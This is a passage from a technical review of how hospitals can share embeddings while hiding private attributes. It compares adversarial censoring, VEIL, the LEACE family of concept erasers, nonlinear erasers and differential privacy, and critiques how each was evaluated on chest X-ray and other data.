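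Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the leaks. If the encoder had learned to hide private attributes only in its training tweets, attackers should have failed on those tweets, but their accuracy on them was still 58% to 64%.

Strengthening the simulated attacker helped only sometimes. Elazar and Goldberg tried making the simulated attackers up to 27 times as wide, raising λ, and using several attackers at once. For race in the emoji task, five simultaneous attackers reduced the new attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, while tripling λ raised it to 60.2%. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed the leak completely.

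Stronger attackers also made training unstable. With λ = 5, the emoji classifier never did better than guessing, and with ten attackers the encoder couldn't learn the task at all. Mandal and colleagues found training unstable with one system for both groups, so they trained a separate one for each. Liu and colleagues warn that the networks need careful synchronisation because they learn at different speeds. A hospital may therefore have to train many encoders and test each with new attackers. It should run the final test on separate patients, because the best encoder's score may be partly due to chance.

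### Attributes nobody named

Training an encoder against an attribute attacker protects only the attribute the attacker is trained to predict. An encoder trained to hide chest tubes won't also hide pacemakers unless those are labelled too. Stadler and colleagues found that hiding one attribute left another exposed. Adding an attacker for each attribute requires more labels and makes training harder to balance.

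Liu and colleagues use a reconstruction attacker to try to protect everything else, since it needs no labels for S. But squared error depends mostly on large areas of an image, so an encoder can make the background impossible to rebuild and still reveal a small detail.

### VEIL

A more recent method tries to avoid naming attributes by compressing records until little except the task information remains. Samuelson (2023), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, describes VEIL, a pipeline that keeps the encoder at the site and exports only short lists of numbers. The paper is dated 2023, but the results here come from its 2026 version. Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, claims that VEIL protects records without the loss of accuracy that other methods cause.

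VEIL uses no simulated attacker, and its loss is a weighted sum of up to four terms. The first measures task error, the second pulls the features of records with the same label towards a common centre, and the third keeps the overall layout of the features similar to PCA's. The fourth rewards accurate reconstruction, but Samuelson recommends giving it a weight of zero, or a small weight if the features start to collapse to a single point.

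VEIL's apparent gain in accuracy depends on which model the recipient uses. One test predicted a song's release year from 90 measurements of its sound, which VEIL compressed to 16 numbers. Samuelson measured R², the share of the variation in release year that a model explains. With a linear model, R² was 0.23 on the raw data and 0.33 on VEIL's features. With XGBoost, a stronger model based on decision trees, it was 0.333 on the raw data and 0.339 on VEIL's features. Most of the apparent gain came from VEIL's neural encoder capturing nonlinear patterns that a linear model couldn't learn from raw data. Still, VEIL didn't lose accuracy in this test, and it slightly beat neural networks trained on raw data in two tests on loan and credit-card defaults and one on mammograms.

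Samuelson tested VEIL on eight datasets against attackers who tried to rebuild records, infer attributes, estimate facts about a whole group, detect who was in the training data, or copy the recipient's model. Attribute inference succeeded on two of the datasets. The private attribute was whether a handwritten digit was odd in one, and whether a pictured garment was for the upper body in the other. Both attributes follow from the task label, so these attacks are not evidence of conditional leakage, which is leakage beyond what the label reveals.

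The failed attacks are weaker evidence of privacy than they appear. Samuelson also tested how well an attacker could infer a private attribute from the recipient's predictions alone. The table shows the gain in accuracy over a baseline that used neither the features nor the predictions.

| Dataset | Attack on VEIL's features | Attack on the recipient's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 35 points | 43 points |
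| Clothing | 40 points | 23 points |
| Songs | 9 points (not significant) | 14 points |
| Company financial reports | 0 points | 46 points |

Neither attack had a statistically significant gain on the other four datasets. The recipient computes its predictions from the features, so the best attack on the features must do at least as well as the best attack on the predictions. If both tests used the same private attribute, as Samuelson's description suggests, the attack on the features of the financial reports missed a leak of at least 46 points, so its gain of zero isn't evidence of protection.

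The reconstruction test has a similar problem. Samuelson gave the attacker matching pairs of records and features to train a decoder, which is a generous assumption in the attacker's favour. But on the clothing pictures, the decoder scored −45.3, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average picture. Any working decoder can get about 0 by ignoring the features, and one that used them should have done better. A simple classifier could recognise the type of garment from VEIL's features 88% of the time, so an attacker could guess the type and draw an average shirt or shoe.

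Samuelson also offers a proof that nobody can invert the encoder. It assumes that the encoder is continuous, that it outputs fewer numbers than it receives, and that the records vary freely in every direction instead of following a simpler pattern that the attacker knows. Under these assumptions, the encoder must give some different records the same features, so no attacker can recover every record exactly.

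This is correct, but it is a much weaker guarantee than privacy. Suppose a record consists of a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and the encoder sends the age and weight unchanged. The proof still applies because nobody can recover the blood pressure exactly, but the other two values are exposed. Real images also follow strong patterns, so they may not vary as freely as the proof assumes.

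The paper also argues that an attacker's chance of recovering a record is practically zero. For an attacker who has the encoder, Samuelson gives the chance of recovering a record of D 32-bit numbers as 1/2^(32D). This assumes that every possible string of bits is equally likely and consistent with the features, which would be true only if the features contained no information about the record.

Samuelson wrongly argues that an attacker without the encoder faces infinite uncertainty because the record could have any number of columns, even if the probability falls exponentially with the number. With 16 features, the record has at least 17 columns. If each further column is half as likely as the one before, the expected number of columns is 18, and the uncertainty is at most about 578 bits. A participating hospital wouldn't have to guess the number anyway, since it would know which columns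 the group uses. If all the hospitals ran the same encoder so that their features matched, it would also have the encoder.

VEIL's compression may still offer some protection. For the two default-prediction tasks and the mammograms, it reduced each record to two numbers, which are probably little more than a prediction of Y. They can hold less information about unrelated private attributes, but they are also of little use to the recipient for any other task. The encoder already does most of the prediction, so the hospitals still need a way to train it on records that they can't pool.

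## Can a private attribute be erased from finished embeddings?

A hospital that uses a public foundation model often can't retrain it, but it can change the embeddings before releasing them. The hospital uses some records for which it knows the private attribute S to find a transformation, called an eraser, that makes S harder to predict. It then applies the eraser to every embedding it shares. The simplest erasers are formulas, so they need no simulated attacker and avoid the unstable training that makes censoring difficult.

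### Equal averages defeat linear predictors

A linear predictor scores each patient with a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A group's average score is therefore the score of its average features. If treated and untreated patients have the same average features, every linear predictor gives both groups the same average score.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that features are "linearly guarded" if and only if their averages are equal across groups. This means no linear predictor of S has a lower expected error than a constant guess. The proof covers every convex error measure, including squared error and the usual measure for classification. With a convex measure, replacing a predictor's scores within each group with their average never increases the expected error. If the groups have equal average features, a linear predictor's average score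 is the same for both, so this replacement produces a constant guess.

Giving every group the same average embedding doesn't hide a private attribute from nonlinear predictors. Suppose the attribute is whether a patient was treated, and one feature is −2 for half of the treated patients, 2 for the other half, and 0 for everyone untreated. Both groups average 0, but anyone with the embeddings can pick out the treated patients by checking whether that feature is nonzero.

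### The LEACE formula

Many transformations equalise the averages, including one that replaces every feature with zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear one that changes the features least, measured by the average squared distance. Let μ be the average features, C the table of variances and covariances between features, and c_S = Cov(Z, S), which points from one group's average towards the other's. The erased features are

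Z′ = Z − C^(1/2) P C^(−1/2) (Z − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, uses P to keep only the part along the direction linked to S, and undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original features.

For a yes-or-no attribute, this simplifies to

Z′ = Z − t · c_S, where t = c_Sᵀ C⁻¹ (Z − μ) / (c_Sᵀ C⁻¹ c_S).

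The number t is proportional to the difference between the best linear guess of S from a patient's features and the average guess. LEACE shifts each patient's features just enough to cancel that difference. The site needs to know S for the patients it uses to fit the formula, but not for the patients it applies the formula to.

In a small example from Belrose and colleagues, adapted here to four patients, the second feature equals the first plus 1 for treated patients and the first minus 1 for untreated ones.

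| Patient | Treated? | Original features | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| B | No | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| C | Yes | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| D | No | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |

Treated patients average (0, 1) and untreated patients average (0, −1), so c_S points along the second feature. With S coded as 1 and −1, t is the second feature minus the first. Subtracting t from the second feature makes the two features equal, and both groups now average (0, 0). Setting the second feature to zero would also erase treatment, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.

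In a test on short biographies, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings of BERT, a language model. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. A retrained classifier predicted the person's profession with 78.1% accuracy, down from 79.3% before the erasure.

### When treatment depends on the diagnosis

LEACE does not use the task label Y, which is a problem if Y and S are linked. For example, the same 1,000 invented patients could have just two numbers as features. The first, y, is 1 for patients with the diagnosis and −1 for the rest. The second, s, is 1 for treated patients and −1 for untreated ones.

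For these features, c_S = (0.6, 1) and t = s. LEACE therefore turns the second feature into zero for everyone and the first into y − 0.6s:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.4 (400 patients) | 1.6 (100 patients) |
| No diagnosis | −1.6 (100 patients) | −0.4 (400 patients) |

Both columns average 0, so LEACE's guarantee holds. But a recipient who knows the diagnosis can recover every patient's treatment by subtracting the released number from y and dividing by 0.6. Even without the diagnosis, an attacker who knows the table can look up the treatment.

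LEACE also makes the diagnosis harder to predict. Before erasure, the first feature differed by 2 between any patient with the diagnosis and any patient without it. Erasure shrinks this gap to 0.8 when the patient with the diagnosis is treated and the other is not, which is the case for 64% of the pairs used to compute the task AUROC. The four values in the table still separate the diagnoses perfectly, but real scores are noisy. If scores varied around these values with a standard deviation of 1, erasure would lower the AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.92 to 0.79.

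He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. Let q be the share of patients with the diagnosis, ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares treated among patients with and without it, and μ₁ and μ₀ the average features of those two groups. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariance between features and treatment within each group. The law of total covariance splits the overall covariance into a part within the groups and a part between them:

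c_S = q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Overall guarding requires c_S = 0, and guarding within each diagnosis requires c₁ = c₀ = 0. If both hold, the last term must be zero. Since treatment is linked to the diagnosis, ρ₁ − ρ₀ isn't zero, so μ₁ must equal μ₀. The features then have the same average with and without the diagnosis, so no linear model can use them to predict the diagnosis better than a constant guess.

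A release that keeps its linear task signal must therefore give up one kind of guarding. In the example, the released number averages 0.64 for patients with the diagnosis and −0.64 for those without it. With S coded as 1 and 0, the last term is 0.25 × 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.192, so the covariance within each diagnosis must be −0.192 to bring the total to zero. LEACE cancels the link that the diagnosis creates by keeping an opposite link among patients with the same diagnosis.

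### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues argue that a site should give up overall guarding, because the recipient is allowed to know the diagnosis and whatever can be inferred from it. Their method, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), uses the LEACE formula but removes the directions c₁ and c₀ instead of c_S. For yes-or-no labels, it removes at most two directions.

In the example, both directions point along the second feature. TC-LEACE leaves the first feature unchanged and replaces the second with 0.6y, so the release contains the diagnosis twice and nothing else. An attacker can still infer treatment from the diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.8, but no better.

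The site needs patients with known Y and S to fit TC-LEACE. Afterwards it applies the same transformation to everyone, so it doesn't have to know a new patient's diagnosis before sharing the features.

### Chest tubes in 19,237 X-rays

He and colleagues compared the two erasers on CANDID-PTX, the New Zealand chest X-ray collection, with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) as the task and a chest tube as the private attribute. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes are closely linked. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

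They again used separate patients for the eraser, the attackers and the final test, and repeated the experiment five times with different test patients. All scores are AUROCs for RAD-DINO embeddings. The "best attacker" is whichever of logistic regression and a small neural network did better on held-back patients.

| | Unprotected | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
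| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, best attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, best attacker, same diagnosis (conditional AUROC) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, linear attacker, same diagnosis (conditional AUROC) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE is the better choice for a recipient with a linear model. It reduced the loss in task AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042 with almost no change in conditional leakage. Part of the difference could come from keeping the chest-tube shortcut, but TC-LEACE also did better when neither image in a pair showed a tube (0.854 against 0.808).

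The choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE matters much less for a recipient with a small neural network, which lost only 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE. LEACE had mostly made the task information harder for linear models to use, without destroying it.

The private information also largely survived. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker kept more than 70% of its advantage over guessing with either eraser. A hospital therefore can't rely on either one to hide whether a patient has a chest tube from anyone able to train a small neural network.

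The linear attacker's scores show that the linear guarantee also weakened on new patients. TC-LEACE had to estimate one of its directions in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung. In a later exploratory test, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that the site would release. With TC-LEACE, linear attackers then scored about chance, 0.502 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.483 among those with one. With LEACE, they scored 0.564 and 0.530. The neural network's conditional AUROC was 0.655 with TC-LEACE and 0.740 with LEACE. A site that knows S for all the patients in a one-off release could use this approach, but the embeddings would still leak substantial information about S.

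Two other encoders gave similar results, but the tests covered only one medical task and one private attribute. The attackers' held-back data contained only one to nine images with a tube and no collapsed lung, too few to choose the best attacker by its conditional score. He and colleagues therefore used the overall score, which may have understated the leak.

### Why two audits passed the LEACE release

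A hospital might check its erased features by training a linear model to predict S from them. If it uses the same patients on whom it fitted LEACE, the AUROC is always exactly 0.5, because the best linear model gives all those patients the same score. The check therefore doesn't measure how well a neural network could predict S from the features, or how well any model could predict S for new patients.

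Another common audit compares an attacker's score with the best score possible from the diagnosis alone, but it can miss a leak. After LEACE, the best attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the diagnosis-only ceiling of 0.886. About 80% of the pairs of images with and without a tube also differ in diagnosis. LEACE had made those pairs harder to rank, which lowered the overall score and hid the attacker's success on the 20% that share a diagnosis. The conditional AUROC was 0.771, far above 0.578, the threshold He and colleagues had set to rule out chance.

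A hospital that relied on the overall score would also choose the wrong eraser. TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE on this score, 0.857 against 0.804, because it is designed to keep the information about treatment that can be predicted from the diagnosis.

### Orthogonalisation can create a leak

Weber and colleagues proposed another method, orthogonalisation, for chest X-ray embeddings. The site predicts each feature from the private attribute by linear regression and subtracts the prediction. Unlike LEACE, this method uses the true value of the private attribute for every patient in the release.

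Suppose the features contain only the diagnosis, coded as 1 and −1, so they reveal nothing about treatment beyond what the diagnosis does. Treated patients average 0.6 and untreated ones −0.6. Orthogonalisation subtracts 0.6 from every treated patient's number and adds 0.6 to every untreated patient's. The results are 0.4, 1.6, −1.6 and −0.4, the same numbers LEACE produced in the earlier example. Here, though, the original features didn't contain the treatment, and the site added it by orthogonalising them.

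He and colleagues found this effect in real embeddings. Orthogonalisation raised the neural-network attacker's conditional AUROC for chest tubes from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and text. A hospital that used orthogonalisation to hide a closely linked attribute would have revealed less by releasing the original embeddings.

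### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

He and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of face photographs labeled for 40 attributes, to test how much the link between Y and S matters. They took embeddings from four general-purpose encoders and tested 85 pairs of attributes, treating one in each pair as the task and the other as private. Smiling and high cheekbones had the strongest link, with β = 0.68, but most pairs were weakly linked. The attributes aren't sensitive and serve only as stand-ins for ones that are.

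LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage, depending on the encoder. This is even worse than for chest tubes, and weak links didn't help, because LEACE removes only one direction and a neural network can still use all the others.

TC-LEACE improved linear task accuracy mainly for the most closely linked third of the pairs. In that third, it removed about two thirds of the loss on pairs of photographs that differed in the private attribute. It was very slightly worse than LEACE for the least linked third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

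A site can estimate the performance loss from LEACE before using it. The formula from He and colleagues uses only β, how common the attributes are, and how well a linear model performs within each group of S. Across the 85 pairs, its predictions were off by about 0.003 on average. For chest tubes, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

### Preserving the task signal

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to reduce the damage differently in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their eraser, SPLINCE, equalises the averages for S as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between the features and Y unchanged. Among linear transformations that meet both conditions, it changes the features least.

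This has limited benefit. In the example with two features, SPLINCE releases y − 0.6s multiplied by about 1.56, along with a smaller multiple of the same quantity. A recipient who trains a new linear model can do that scaling without SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues proved in general that linear models trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE, because both methods delete the same direction.

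SPLINCE can still help if the recipient uses regularisation or keeps an existing model. With regularised models on biographies, its advantage over LEACE grew as gender and profession became more closely linked in the training data. The test data had no such link, so this measured how well the models performed on a changed population. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE also can't avoid the conflict between overall and within-diagnosis guarding, because it enforces overall guarding and preserves the task signal.

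### Nonlinear erasers

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, an eraser meant to stop every attacker, including nonlinear ones. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which detects smooth functions of the features that correlate with functions of the private attribute S. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the features and S are independent.

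Obliviator trains a small network to make its output less statistically dependent on the private attribute, as measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), while keeping it dependent on the original features and the task labels, if available. It then recombines these outputs to make the remaining useful information easier to preserve, and repeats both steps many times.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on embeddings of biographies and tweets, taking the best result from ten attackers. Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy to about chance, while the best earlier method in each test left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Testing varied attackers mattered because one type can miss information that another finds. With a simpler one-step eraser, neural networks did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, was right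 about 80% of the time. When the researchers compressed the features, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which showed that the eraser had not removed the information.

Accuracy suffers more when the attribute is closely linked to the task. Akbari and colleagues predicted whether tweets were happy or sad while erasing the author's race, and varied how often one race appeared among the happy tweets (with the reverse share among the sad ones). They erased until an attacker could infer race with 55% accuracy:

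| Share of one race among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

In the last row, the features are nearly useless for the task. Obliviator didn't use sentiment labels in this test, and in other tests it usually kept the features more useful when it had task labels. The encoder mattered too. With task labels, Akbari and colleagues erased gender from biography embeddings made by DeepSeek, a larger language model than BERT, with only a mild loss in predicting professions.

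Obliviator is also slower than applying a formula, though its computing needs are modest. Erasing gender from BERT's embeddings without task labels took about 8 minutes on one graphics processor, and two thirds of that time went to reducing the attacker's accuracy from 60% to chance. When BERT had been fine-tuned to predict professions, erasure took up to 98 minutes.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use a simpler objective in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. One network turns the original embedding into erased features, and a second rebuilds the embedding from those features and the true S. Because the second network is given S, the erased features don't need to contain it. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the erased features and S. Simai and colleagues report better results than Obliviator's on biographies, even though their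 method used no task labels.

They also proved that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased features are independent of S, those features keep as much information about the original embedding as any features independent of S could. The proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is unrelated to S, which isn't true when the embedding contains a diagnosis linked to treatment. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, so a site would still have to attack the finished features to know what they leak.

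Both nonlinear erasers try to make the features independent of S across all patients. He and colleagues proved that this can't remove conditional leakage from useful features when S is linked to the task. The three-signal encoder exposed treatment to anyone who knew the diagnosis for the same reason. A hospital worried about recipients who know the diagnosis would need a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis, which He and colleagues didn't build. They recommend access restrictions and data use agreements if such an eraser isn't available.

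## What does adding noise to features cost?

After censoring or erasure, a site still doesn't know how well a stronger attacker would do. Adding random noise can give a proven limit that holds for every attacker and every private attribute, including ones nobody has named. How much this reduces accuracy depends mainly on where the noise goes. Noise added to each patient's features ruins them for most purposes, but accuracy may drop very little if the noise is added to something computed from many patients.

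### Local differential privacy

Under local differential privacy, the site randomises each record's features before sending them. A randomised encoder M satisfies the guarantee with parameters ε and δ if, for any two records x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

P(M(x) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ O) + δ.

With a small ε, every output is almost as likely to come from one record as from any other. The parameter δ allows a small probability that this guarantee fails.

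If ε = 0.9, e^ε is about 2.46, so (ignoring δ) the features can multiply an attacker's odds on any fact about the record by at most 2.46. An attacker who starts 50% sure that a patient was treated can end up at most 71% sure. In the example of 1,000 patients, an attacker who knows the diagnosis starts at 80% and can reach at most 91%.

The diagnosis gets the same protection as the treatment, which is where the cost comes from. The definition makes no exception for the fact that the recipient is supposed to learn. (If the site also sends the true Y without noise, the guarantee doesn't cover Y.)

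Noise can only hide differences of a limited size, so the site first clips its embeddings: if one is longer than 1, the site shrinks it to length 1. Two clipped embeddings can be at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions. This largest possible distance is the sensitivity, Δ. The classical Gaussian mechanism then adds independent normal noise to every number in the embedding, with standard deviation

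σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The proof behind this formula requires ε to be below 1.

### The cost for one embedding

For an embedding of 768 numbers, clipped to length 1, with ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ = 2 × 4.84 / 0.9, or about 10.8. The site adds noise with this standard deviation to each number, and no number in the embedding can be larger than 1. The noise vector has a typical length of 10.8 × √768, or about 300, so it is about 300 times as long as the embedding.

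That ratio slightly overstates the damage, because a classifier can ignore noise in directions it doesn't use. But even if every patient with the diagnosis had one embedding and every patient without it had the exact opposite, a distance of 2 away, the best possible classifier would reach an AUROC of only 0.55 on the noised features. With a more realistic distance of 0.2, it would reach 0.505.

Calibrating the noise more tightly doesn't make the features useful. The calibration in *Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) lowers the noise in this example to about 8.2 per number and raises the best AUROC to only 0.57. The site would need an ε of nearly 1,800 to make the noise vector as short as the signal.

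If the recipient needs only one yes-or-no prediction, the site can do better by making the prediction itself and sending a noisy version of it. With ε = 0.9, the site can send its actual prediction 71% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The recipient can't use the answer for any other task.

Repeated releases weaken the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so a site in split learning that sends a patient's features 50 times, each with ε = 0.9, has a total ε of 45.

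### Why averages survive

The noise is independent for each patient, so it partly cancels in an average. Averaging over 100,000 records shrinks it by a factor of √100,000, or about 316. The noise left in the average embedding has a length of about 0.94, roughly the length of the signal.

The noise in this average is only 0.034 in any single direction. Suppose the diagnosis shifts embeddings by 0.2 in a direction the recipient already knows, and half of the 100,000 patients have it. The difference between the two groups' averages has noise of about 0.07, so the recipient can clearly detect the shift, though nobody could detect it in one patient.

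Finding the direction from the noisy data is harder, because the recipient has to estimate all 768 numbers. The noise in the difference between the averages is then more than nine times as long as the shift, and the recipient would need about 9 million records to make the two equal in length. Sending fewer numbers per patient would reduce the number of records needed.

A recipient with enough records could therefore train a useful model on noised features. Horizontal sites could run that model on their own patients' clean embeddings. Vertical sites would also have to add noise to the features they send for each prediction.

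### Tests on single records

In *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) measured how much noise reduces accuracy in sorting photographs into ten classes. They trained a classifier on public photographs without noise, then tested it on new photographs, each represented by 64 features with noise added. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

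| Noise | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Laplace | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Gaussian (δ = 0.00001) | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| PrivUnit2 | 12.0% | 36.2% |
| PrivUnit2, reshaped | 14.1% | 58.4% |

PrivUnit2 sends a random direction that is somewhat more likely to be close to the embedding's own. In the last row, Ha and colleagues used a public classifier to find the directions that matter most for the task. They stretched the features in those directions before clipping and adding noise, then reversed the stretching. This leaves less noise in those directions and more in the others. The stretching doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it depends only on public data, but it makes the features less useful for other tasks.

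Even with this improvement, the classifier lost 25 points at ε = 10, where the definition allows an output to be 22,000 times as likely with one record as with another. Researchers who need usable single records sometimes use much larger values. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tests methods for rewriting texts at ε values of 250, 1,000 and 2,500. At such values the theorem guarantees practically nothing, so any protection has to be tested with attacks. The nominal ε is also a poor way to compare methods. Those that altered texts word by word had smaller values than the others but protected private attributes less.

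### Noise on totals instead of patients

If someone trustworthy holds all 100,000 clean embeddings, they can compute the average first and add noise once. Replacing one patient's embedding moves the average by at most 2/100,000, so the noise vector has a length of 0.003, compared with 0.94 when every patient's features get their own noise. This approach, ordinary or central differential privacy, limits what the published result reveals about any one record, but it doesn't protect the records from whoever computes the result.

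A phone holds only one person's data, so adding noise to totals across many people means trusting an outsider. A hospital already holds its patients' records, so it can add noise to its own totals without trusting anyone new. It needs enough patients to keep the noise low, and with 1,000 the noise vector has a length of 0.3. The recipient also gets only the totals the hospital chooses to release, with no rows for individual patients.

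Sites can add noise to model updates for the same reason. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) did this with Swedish health records, though they shared no features. They divided data on 660,427 people among four simulated county sites and used ten variables to predict heart attacks and heart failure within four years. The noise harmed logistic regression, which had 11 parameters, more than a neural network with 66. A small model therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy, even though noise is added to fewer parameters. Encrypting the updates instead gave about the same accuracy as pooling the records, but required more computing.

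### Synthetic embeddings

Totals can also describe a whole population of embeddings, from which a computer can draw as many artificial ones as the recipient wants. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, turned each image into 768 numbers with CLIP, a public image model. For each task label, they then

1. grouped the embeddings into clusters, using a differentially private method,
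2. computed each cluster's size, average and spread, with noise added to each,
3. drew artificial embeddings from bell-shaped distributions with those averages and spreads,
4. trained a small neural network on the artificial embeddings.

Drawing more embeddings doesn't use up any more of the privacy budget, because the site has already added all the noise.

On Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images used to detect the spread of breast cancer, this network reached 93.1% accuracy with ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001. The best published model without privacy protection reached 95.7%. On everyday photographs in ten classes, Zhou and colleagues reached 96.6% with ε = 1. Ha and colleagues reached at most about 14% at the same ε, on altered photographs from the same benchmark. Their encoder was weaker, but the main difference is that Zhou and colleagues added noise only to cluster totals and tested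 their network on clean embeddings.

These guarantees apply per image, not per patient. Camelyon17 images are small tiles cut from microscope slides, and a patient can contribute many. In the worst case, ε for a patient with 100 tiles is 100 times the stated value. Zhou and colleagues also tuned the number of clusters and the clipping without counting that tuning towards ε.

In their version, one party holds all the embeddings. *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs* introduces DP-CVAE, a method for several hospitals. Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, tested it further. Each hospital trains a neural network with two parts. One part compresses an embedding to a few numbers, and the other, the decoder, turns those numbers and a task label back into an embedding. At each training step, the hospital clips every image's gradient, averages the gradients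 and adds noise. It sends only the decoder to a server, which averages the hospitals' decoders. Every hospital can then feed random numbers and a label into the shared decoder to generate labelled embeddings.

Nguyen compared this with a simpler method, DP-kSame, in which a hospital averages about ten similar embeddings, adds noise and shares the result. Both methods used ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 per image. Nguyen divided the abdominal CT images, which show 11 organs, among ten sites. The lymph-node images are a small part of Camelyon17 and come from five hospitals.

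| Method | Noise | CT accuracy | Lymph-node accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated classifier | No | 72.3% | 88.8% |
| Local classifiers guided by shared class averages | No | 76.9% | 94.1% |
| DP-kSame | Yes | 76.4% | 92.2% |
| DP-CVAE | Yes | 77.0% | 94.6% |

The table can't establish that privacy leaves performance unchanged, even though it looks that way. In the last two rows, each hospital combined a classifier trained on the shared data with one trained on its own clean embeddings, and on average gave its own classifier about 70% of the weight. DP-CVAE beats the second row, the closest comparison to hospitals working alone, by at most half a point, which is well within the variation between runs. The federated classifier may also have done badly because Nguyen trained it with a different optimiser.

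The noise formula makes the DP-kSame result look even less informative. Nguyen clipped embeddings to length 1.5, so replacing one of ten can move their average by at most 0.3. The formula then gives noise of 1.3 per number. The full noise vector is about 36 long, 24 times the maximum length of the average itself, so the shared averages can't have contributed much to the 92.2% accuracy. DP-kSame's formal guarantee is also incomplete, because the hospital forms the clusters and picks their labels without noise, and one patient can affect both.

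Two attacks tried to tell whether a given image was in the training data, and they did about as well as guessing against either method. That fits the theory, but neither attack tried to infer a private attribute. Synthetic embeddings include no row for a particular patient, so an attacker can't simply run a chest-tube detector on that patient's row. The attacker can still learn how tubes affect embeddings in general and apply that to real embeddings from elsewhere.

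DP-CVAE's embeddings stayed about as similar to the real ones when Nguyen lowered ε to 0.01. Nguyen takes this as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that the similarity measure doesn't capture most of the important differences, since a model can learn very little from a few hundred images per hospital at such a low ε.

### Protecting only similar records

Local differential privacy requires any two records to be hard to tell apart, however different they are. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses a weaker condition for text, metric local differential privacy, which replaces e^ε with e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between the two records. Similar texts stay hard to distinguish, but the protection weakens as the distance grows.

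Margaryan and Gupta instead choose a radius r and apply the usual ε to any two records within that distance. The noise is proportional to r. In the example with 768 numbers, protecting records up to 0.2 apart instead of 2 would cut the noise to about 1.1 per number. The best AUROC for distinguishing two groups of patients separated by a distance of 2 would rise from 0.55 to 0.91. The lower noise helps the recipient if the diagnosis moves embeddings a long way, and it helps an attacker just as much if the private attribute moves them that far.

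Margaryan and Gupta tested their method on classifiers that a trusted party trained on clean embeddings, with noise added to the finished classifiers. They used ε = 2 and set r to the median distance between records with the same label. Their method sorted bank customers' questions into 77 types with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for standard differential privacy. For news topics, where standard noise had hardly reduced accuracy, their method raised it from 85.6% to 86.2%.

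They also simulated an attacker who knew every training record but one and had ten candidates for the last. The attacker picked the right candidate about as often with either method. But all ten candidates were within the protected radius, and about half of all pairs with the same label are further apart than that. The guarantee also doesn't cover a change of label. It is a reasonable choice for preventing exact reconstruction, but a poor one for hiding a chest tube that changes the embedding a lot.

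### Is least privilege any cheaper?

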